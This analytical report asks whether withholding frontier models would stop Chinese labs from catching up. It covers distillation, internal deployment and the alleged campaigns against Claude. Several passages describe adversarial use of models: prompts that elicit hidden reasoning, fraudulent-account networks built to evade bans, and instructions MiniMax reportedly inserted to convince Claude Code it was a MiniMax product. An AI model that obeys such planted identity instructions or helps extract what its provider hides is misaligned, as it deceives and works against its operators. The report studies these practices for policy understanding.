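# Would withholding the best AI models end fast following?

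## Fast following, public release and internal deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Very few companies can build one, and since 2023 the most capable has always come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over the same period, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures it on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single estimate of capability.

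One reason the gap stays this small is fast following, in which a follower builds on what the leader has shown or released to reach the same capability within months and at lower cost. The obvious source is a public release, meaning a model that general customers can use through an app, a paid interface or downloadable weights. A leading company could instead keep a finished model internal and use it to help build the next one. Whether followers could still keep up depends partly on how developers make these models and on what others can learn from a release.

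### How developers make a frontier model

A model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which is a large part of why compute (the computing power for experiments, training and serving customers) matters so much in this field. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions.

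The developer then trains the model on examples that pair a request with a good response, often with the working written out, and the model learns to respond in the same way. People used to write most of these examples, but stronger models now write many of them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes capturing and scaling up such synthetic data as a large share of the daily work of improving models.

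In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task. When a computer can do the grading, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running a program through a set of tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A follower can use it without a stronger model to imitate, provided it has the tasks, the checker and enough compute. Models trained this way usually write out a long chain of working, called the reasoning text or reasoning trace, before they answer.

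Post-training consists of training on examples and reinforcement learning. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is loose. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) recommends mixing in text from frontier models well before post-training begins, even midway through pretraining. A follower can be closer to the frontier in one stage than in another. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* assesses the model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, and puts its post-training nearer the frontier than its pretraining.

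### What a release exposes

Leading companies mostly sell access to their models through an app or a paid interface. Customers send text and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can log the traffic, cap it or close an account, but customers can otherwise get as many answers as they will pay for. A follower can train its own model on those answers, which developers call distillation.

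Reasoning text reveals more than an answer does, because it shows the steps as well as the result. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, notes that companies typically obscure the full reasoning from users and that some outsiders try to extract it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, routinely show their full reasoning.

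An open-weight release also gives away the model itself, and the company cannot take the weights back. Anyone with the hardware can retrain the model or inspect its internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Developers who distil with full access can train on these internals, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, while an outsider who only queries the model has only its outputs.

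Technical reports reveal methods. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), recounts how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Leaders and followers can trade places, since the leader is whoever has the most capable model at a given time.

A release also shows competitors that an approach works. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024. But Arbel and Tokson argue that the release answered the main open question, which was whether the approach could scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others know it is possible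 and work harder to repeat it. A company can reveal this much by announcing a model, even if it doesn't let anyone use it.

### Fast following, independent invention and theft

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, has a compact way to write this down. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower's capability grows each month by

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

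The first term is what the follower's own researchers find. The second is diffusion, the knowledge that the follower gets from the leader. δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. If δ is 0.1, a follower 20 points behind gains two points that month from the leader's work, in addition to its own progress. If the follower pulls ahead, the diffusion term drops to zero. Economists would call the second term a spillover, because the follower gets the knowledge without paying the full cost of discovering it.

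Independent invention is the first term alone. A follower might arrive at the same technique a few months after the leader because both were working on the same problem with similar tools, and it would have got there had the leader published nothing. From outside this can look exactly like fast following, and most real models mix the two. Moonshot, according to *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, is clearly innovating and also clearly distilling. (That piece uses "fast following" more narrowly, for studying a model's outputs and copying techniques, as distinct from distilling it directly. The wider sense suits a question about releases better, since both practices need the leader to have put something out.)

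Theft means taking what the leader has not released, especially by copying the model's weights from its servers. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that current cybersecurity cannot prevent a state from doing this. Theft could continue after releases stopped, so it has to be considered separately from fast following.

Distillation through fake accounts breaches the seller's terms, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, calls it industrial espionage. This section treats it as fast following, whatever its legal status, because it works only on a model that outsiders can query and a company can stop it by withholding that model.

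"Seven months behind" is also ambiguous. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose a follower's new model matches one that the leader finished six months ago. The backward-looking lag is six months. If the leader has sped up since then and the follower has not, the forward-looking lag is longer, because the follower, at its usual pace, will need more than six months to make the progress that the leader made in six.

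### Withheld models and internal deployment

A withheld model is a finished model that its developer has not publicly released. It may stay inside the company or go to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Even a company that means to release everything has some gap, because testing takes time.

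*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether rival firms can sustain an agreement to slow down, treats this gap as a lag before a firm's internal capabilities become visible and begin to earn money. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

Writers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. The usual definition comes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adopts this definition but excludes systems still in development until they are doing actual work.

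Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to defining internal deployment as exclusively internal use. They count any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. For instance, OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding product, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The exclusive-use definition would exclude a product on general sale even when the developer is using it to help build its successor. Charnock and colleagues would use the separate term "unreleased models" for models that nobody outside the developer can use.

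Their objection has some force. Kwon and Casper's own opening example is Claude Code working on Anthropic's private code, but Anthropic also sells Claude Code. The example fits an exclusive-use definition only if the specially configured internal system counts as different from the product. It arguably does, since Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, including the ability to launch training runs.

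In discussing fast following, it helps to distinguish internal deployment from withholding. "Internal deployment" can mean use inside the company that built the model, especially for AI research, and "withheld" can mean that the model isn't available to the public. A publicly sold model may speed up the leader's research, but followers can use it to speed up theirs too. A withheld model helps only the leader and any partners with access.

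### Why fast following might steady competition between states

Some writers on an AI race between the United States and China are reassured by how quickly capabilities spread. Governments that want to race usually hope to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If that lead has to be big, and rivals are never more than months behind, no one gets it. Neither side then has much reason to gamble on safety to pull ahead, or to strike first for fear of what the other is about to have.

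In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues against what he calls the durable lead assumption. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that gaining a few months' speed doesn't justify giving up safety rules. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that a leader who accelerates often speeds up its competitors too.

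Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game between two states. As the racers see it, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing then gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may need a lead that is hard to get. With those numbers, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. It still does better by racing if the rival races (1 against 0), so a state that fears its rival will race still has a reason to race. They offer the figures as a crude illustration of how the outcomes rank.

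Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It says a neck-and-neck race is destabilising because it pushes companies on both sides to release sooner and test less, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be much better.

### The argument that withholding would end fast following

The reassuring picture has an exception that Arbel and Tokson and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum both take up, with some scepticism: AI that speeds up AI research. Parker Whitfill, in a short undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that even this would protect a lead. Suppose a company trains a model that helps to train a better one, which helps to train a better one still. A fast follower could take the last of these and use it to train the next, and would be in front without having paid for the earlier steps. The natural reply, which commenters gave, is that the company need not let anyone have its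 best model. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Followers keep up because of what leaders release.
2. Leading companies will stop releasing their best models.
3. Those models, at work inside the companies, will speed up the leaders' research.
4. Therefore followers will fall behind for good.

Fast followers may not depend much on public releases. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close through distillation and through loopholes in American chip export controls, and only distillation is related to releasing models. Beren thinks that people have oversold distillation from frontier models and disputes that losing it would substantially slow Chinese labs.

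Leading companies may also keep releasing their best models, because customers pay for the compute and a company that holds back leaves sales to its competitors. Stix and colleagues, however, expect that companies may increasingly reduce outside access to gain a competitive advantage. People replying to Whitfill suggest that companies could restrict access only partly, by selling weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or a limited volume of use.

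Stix and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all dynamic in which the leading company is best placed to extend its lead, because it can use its models to automate its own research. Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity eventually limiting progress. If chip supply is the main limit on research, a more capable internal model will not speed it up much.

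Even if all three premises hold, it is a strong claim that fast following would end for good. The lag might grow from seven months to two years and stay there, rather than grow every year. Followers may automate their own research somewhat later, using their own models, and Arbel and Tokson expect them to catch up soon after that unless self-improvement brings exponential returns. A follower could also steal the weights, as one of the replies to Whitfill warns, and erase the lead without any release.

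## What followers take from a released model

Distillation is the best-documented way that followers learn from a released model. How much a follower would lose if it had to stop distilling depends on what it gets from distillation today and whether it could get the same thing another way.

### Distilling a model through its answers

A follower first needs many prompts on tasks that its own model does badly, varied enough for the model to learn a skill rather than a few stock replies. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, puts the usual number at around a million. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. Many of them need a matching environment, which is software where a model can attempt the task and a program can check the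 result. Followers can also use the leader's model to create tasks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), distillers either collect good answers from Claude or have it generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

A single prompt of this kind looks harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning, which any customer might ask for. The activity becomes recognizable when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

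The follower then collects the answers and, if it can get round the leader's efforts to hide it, the reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This reasoning may differ from what the model originally did, but it is still a worked solution. The Frontier Model Forum describes another approach, in which the follower submits a chain of reasoning and asks the stronger model to criticise and improve it.

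Lambert thinks that answers would be very hard to train on without the original reasoning, and that followers get that reasoning by making the interface do things its owner didn't intend. Training on text obtained this way would also explain why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, since a model that learns by predicting text picks up the phrases that recur in it.

The follower then throws out bad answers. It can run the code, compare the maths answers with known ones, and have another model score everything else. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of Chinese documents, gives a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's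 family of models. Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

Correct answers can still make bad training data. In Interconnects, Lambert mentions many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. The strongest model isn't reliably the best teacher either. Lambert says that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that a smaller model they wouldn't have expected often works best. If that holds for the Chinese labs, they would lose less than one might expect when a leading lab withholds its best model.

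Finally, the follower trains its model to predict the text it has kept, much as in pretraining. The model can then attempt problems in roughly the teacher's manner, which is useful mostly because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and all of them fail, they all get the same score, so the training can't favour one over another. If the distilled examples raise the success rate to one in 30, a couple of the 64 attempts will probably succeed, and the developer can train the model to make attempts like those more often. Developers call the examples used to prepare a model for reinforcement learning cold-start data.

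During reinforcement learning, the teacher's answers are of little direct use. Beren explains that training on another model's outputs at this point does harm, because the model needs to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects, and a follower can't get them from anyone else's model.

### Why this differs from classical distillation

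The word "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, and the technique they described trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next fragment of text. Call the teacher's probability for fragment v p(v), and the student's q(v). In classical distillation the developer adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

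−Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 fragments, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. An outsider who has only the teacher's answer knows which fragment y the teacher produced, and can only minimise

−log q(y)

Suppose the teacher model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90 percent of the time and "Sydney" seven percent. In classical distillation, the student gets both probabilities, and those of every other possible completion, from one pass over the sentence. An outsider's student sees only the answer the teacher gives, usually "Canberra". With enough repeated queries the difference disappears, because the teacher's answers occur in proportion to their probabilities. But that could take a very large number of queries for each sentence, and Interconnects prefers to call what the Chinese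 labs do training on synthetic data.

Some methods combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which the follower sends the same prompts to its own model (the student) and the released model (the teacher), then trains a third model, called a discriminator, to tell their answers apart. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for answers that the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's. The student learns from its own attempts but still imitates the teacher, and the follower needs only the teacher's outputs.

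A company could withhold its strongest model and still use it to train a smaller one for sale. Interconnects says that frontier labs keep some models purely internal and use them to generate training data. It attributes much of the success of an early Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, to distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. Followers who distilled the smaller model would get some of the withheld model's skill.

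### Released models as judges and research tools

Automatic checking works for maths and much of programming, but no simple program can judge the quality of a legal memo. A strong language model can at least try. The follower gives it a list of criteria and uses its scores in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers this way. The follower can also ask for the reasons behind each score. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these reveal how the stronger model finds errors and how much weight it gives each one.

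The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important to performance. Lambert disagrees, arguing that model graders are messy and that a lab could not afford to consult a top model about every attempt. DeepSeek also collected few samples, so Lambert suspects that it used them for a small experiment or to help start off an internal model. The second possibility matters more for a follower facing a cut-off, because a lab that has trained its own grader on Claude's scores can keep using it after losing access to Claude.

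Engineers can also use the released model in their own work. The joint advisory on distillation from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes how MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own software, and inserted instructions meant to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product. Anthropic lists this sort of use alongside distillation among the ways Chinese labs have kept up. The model saves engineers time even if none of its output enters a training set, so far as its owner lets it help with AI research. Followers lose that help when they lose access, unless they have a comparable model of their own.

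Many uses are harder to classify. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a lab that uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of data, then trains a small model on it to turn PDFs into clean text. The small model processes a huge number of documents, and the lab trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert leaves open whether the new model is a distillation of GPT. Such work is attractive to a lab that is short of chips because the processing runs on the leader's chips. According to Interconnects, getting round a ban on using an American model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

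### How much a student learns

The cleanest measurements come from Epoch AI's comparison of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, with versions of Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. R1 has open weights and shows its reasoning. AIME and MATH are sets of competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each fragment of text.

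| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter student scores within five points of its teacher on MATH but more than 22 points below it on GPQA. The smallest student's GPQA score isn't far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Distillation seems to transfer a way of working through problems better than it transfers knowledge, at least into small models.

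Followers can distil R1 with only about four billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Epoch AI estimates that a distilled model needs several times less pretraining compute than an ordinary one to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given score on MATH. Epoch AI finds it suspicious that the estimates differ so much between the two tests, and looks for evidence across a broader range of tasks.

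The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. But distillation was only one part of how Ai2 built it, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distilled from larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Neither the saving in data nor the saving in parameters converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation might reduce compute several-fold across a broad set of tasks.

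In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. If distillation makes a follower's compute three times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to a little over threefold, which is a large improvement but still leaves the follower well behind.

Epoch AI adds several reasons for caution. A small student model can't learn everything from its teacher, and Epoch would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation. Leading developers could also keep their most powerful models to themselves or limit them to selected customers.

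The R1 figures also come from conditions that favour the student, because DeepSeek distilled its own model with full access to the reasoning and nobody trying to stop it. A follower using fake accounts to query a model that hides its reasoning would probably learn less from each answer, though it could make up for some of that by collecting more answers.

### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs that want it go through resellers, which the American agencies call transfer stations. The resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts and pass customers' requests on to Claude and other models. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests to make it harder to spot. The agencies say labs also buy premium subscriptions in bulk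 for teams of developers to share, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, which targeted coding and the use of software tools, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which also targeted computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000. In some of those, DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

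Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made its own accusation that month, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and were systematically harvesting outputs, as Just Security reports. By April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused mostly China-based actors of running deliberate campaigns through proxy accounts, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios also conceded that the resulting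 models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, though they are similar and sell for less.

The largest allegation came in June, in a letter from Anthropic to senators and White House officials. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

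Then, on 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within a week, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's leading model, to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued in the same statement that the practice was widespread in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September, the American agencies named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,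 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, 2026).

The ministry has a point about other developers. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." According to Interconnects, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models also owe much to distillation from Chinese open-weight models.

### What the counts can show

Anthropic's figures for the four companies total about 45 million exchanges. They come from its own logs, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified them. The think tank SCSP points this out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, and notes that the figures are lower bounds covering different periods. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls against them. Still, it has described how it made the attributions. It matched internet addresses and request data, traced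 some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, linked Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published plans. This is reasonably good evidence of who sent the requests, but much weaker evidence of how useful the answers were.

An exchange can be one line or a long programming session. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax, or 150 to 400 billion in total. Epoch AI guesses about 100 billion for MiniMax alone. Both estimates are far more than the four billion tokens that sufficed for R1, and Interconnects agrees that so much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. It calls DeepSeek's share negligible, but at the same rate DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and the upper figure is almost enough for the R1 experiment.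 DeepSeek's exchanges were probably shorter, and it divided them among several purposes, so Interconnects may well be right, though the number of exchanges doesn't prove it.

The counts also don't show how many answers survived filtering or ended up in a finished model, and they leave out answers taken from companies that didn't notice or report it. Some of the traffic may have come from engineers getting help with their work.

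The agencies' account is more specific about which models the labs used, but some of its dates are hard to reconcile. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, so the original V3 and R1 can't have been trained on their outputs. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later.

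They also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late for its outputs to have affected K3, though they could help train later models. Both may be true if Moonshot collected the data but had little time to use it.

The AsiaOne story is based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers collecting answers and code from American models, companies building software to automate the process, and specialist workers preparing the results for training smaller models. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was that the result of one expensive query could be reused many times. Because these documents are first-hand accounts, there is little doubt that the practice is real and widespread. But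 they can't show how much weaker Chinese models would be without it, and many of the examples concern small, specialised models rather than China's frontier models.

Old teacher models are surprisingly common. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. OpenAI had released GPT-4o almost two years earlier.

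### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

Anthropic says that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In support, it quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" the country's labs rely on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that spares them from investing in their own data pipelines. The American agencies go further and call distillation the core of the labs' strategy. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

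The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a lab would take millions of cheap answers even if the alternative cost only somewhat more. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model is better evidence that the company cared about having the latest model to learn from, at least for programming.

The timing of the catch-up doesn't support a simple account of distillation's role either. SCSP reads approximate values off Epoch AI's chart of capability scores and puts the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The distillation campaigns the agencies describe began in late 2024, after most of the narrowing had happened, and the lead grew again while they were under way. Chinese labs may have distilled earlier without anyone recording it,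 and without distillation they might have fallen further behind in 2025. SCSP itself warns that the convergence can't be used to separate home-grown progress from distillation.

Beren, whose own company Zyphra also distils, argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the labs do themselves, and that a cold start is convenient but unnecessary. If a model solves a problem only occasionally, its developer can have it try many times, train it on the successes and repeat. In Beren's view, the usual obstacles are a shortage of varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, unreliable checkers, and the engineering needed to run the process at scale. Access to Claude solves none of these outright, but it may help a little with the first, since Anthropic claims that distillers also have Claude generate tasks.

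Beren's best evidence is an experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek took a version of V3 that had only been pretrained and gave it reinforcement learning without any cold-start examples. The model learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. This is strong evidence that a lab can skip the reasoning traces. It doesn't quite show that a lab can manage without American models altogether, because the agencies allege that DeepSeek used outputs from American models for V3 as well. Beren raises a similar doubt about a recent Microsoft model that supposedly learned to reason from scratch, because reasoning traces are now all over the internet.

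Labs that could no longer distill might get their data from human experts instead. American labs already pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren calls this distilling from humans, and sees no reason why Chinese experts couldn't do the same work. Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs and found no full-fledged industry supplying such data. One team had tried local suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. But Xu considers the problem fairly easy to solve, much easier than making advanced chipmaking machines, and expects suppliers to appear once the labs want them. If suppliers do appear, losing distillation would be a temporary setback for some labs. Neither Beren nor Xu estimates how long it would last. It could be a few months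 or well over a year, a wide range given that the whole lag averages seven months.

Xu expects independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they are short of good data. Labs inside large technology companies can get data from the parent's products, as ByteDance can with video. Xu pointed out that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. Soon afterwards, the allegation against Alibaba became public, with the largest count of all. Five of the six companies the agencies name are independent, so the distinction may still hold in general, but having a rich parent evidently doesn't remove the incentive to distill.

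Lambert is less dismissive of distillation than Beren is. He writes in Interconnects that it can help a lab catch up much faster in a particular skill, especially if the lab has no training process for that skill yet. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to the post-training of Chinese models, or that anyone could easily express its benefit as months of lag. He has since argued that the benefit is shrinking, as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

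Some think a cut-off could backfire. Xu suggests that labs that rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off would help the United States for a while but strengthen its competitors later. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that relying on their own method would stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. On this view, anyone who wants to keep China behind might prefer to let some distillation continue.

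Most of this dispute is about losing American models entirely, but withholding only the best ones would take away less. Followers could still query the older and smaller models that leaders kept selling, and they could distil open-weight models, including each other's, without fake accounts. Lambert's experience with teacher models suggests that these substitutes are often good enough, as does the continued use of GPT-4o.

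Released models would be least adequate for teaching skills that only the withheld model has. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model moves into a new domain. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect a frontier model's solutions and use them as its first training examples. If that model were unavailable and no released model could solve the problems, the follower would have to get its first solutions by paying experts or by using its own compute for repeated attempts.

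## What reaches followers when they cannot query the model

Outsiders can't distil a model they never get to use. But followers also learn from leaders in several ways that don't require access to the model, and withholding it blocks only some of these.

### Knowing that something works

Followers can at least learn from a leader that a result is possible. They learn this as soon as the news gets out, and it saves them some searching. Suppose a lab has five promising research directions, each takes two months to test, and only one works. Testing them one at a time in random order would take six months on average to find the right one. If a competitor's announcement makes clear which one works, the lab needs two months. The real saving may be larger, because a lab that doesn't know whether any of the five will work may give up early or never commit the chips.

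OpenAI's o1 is the best-known test of how much still reaches followers. Customers could use o1-preview from 12 September 2024, but OpenAI showed them only a summary of the model's reasoning. A follower could easily collect o1's answers but not its full reasoning, which Lambert thinks distillers need most. DeepSeek still released R1 four months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran models from this period on a common set of benchmarks and found that R1 began 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer.

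By September 2024, DeepSeek already had public clues and its own research to build on. OpenAI had published a paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI. Cloutier and colleagues think both moves pointed towards reasoning models. They add that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing power to think before answering. DeepSeek had also published its own reinforcement learning method for maths early that year. R1 was therefore partly an independent invention, which fits Arbel and Tokson's view that o1's release mattered because it showed the approach could scale.

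Followers couldn't work out the full method from the public clues. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they succeeded with a simpler method than process rewards or tree search. When they tried process rewards, the benefits didn't justify the extra computation. They also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but couldn't make it scale.

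### How R1-Zero learned to reason

R1-Zero is the model from the experiment that Beren cites, in which DeepSeek gave the pretrained V3 reinforcement learning without cold-start examples. The questions covered maths, programming and logic, and a computer could check the answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for setting out the reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

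advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four attempts are correct and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones and less likely to produce attempts like the wrong ones. The calculation does not depend on how a person or another model would have solved the problem.

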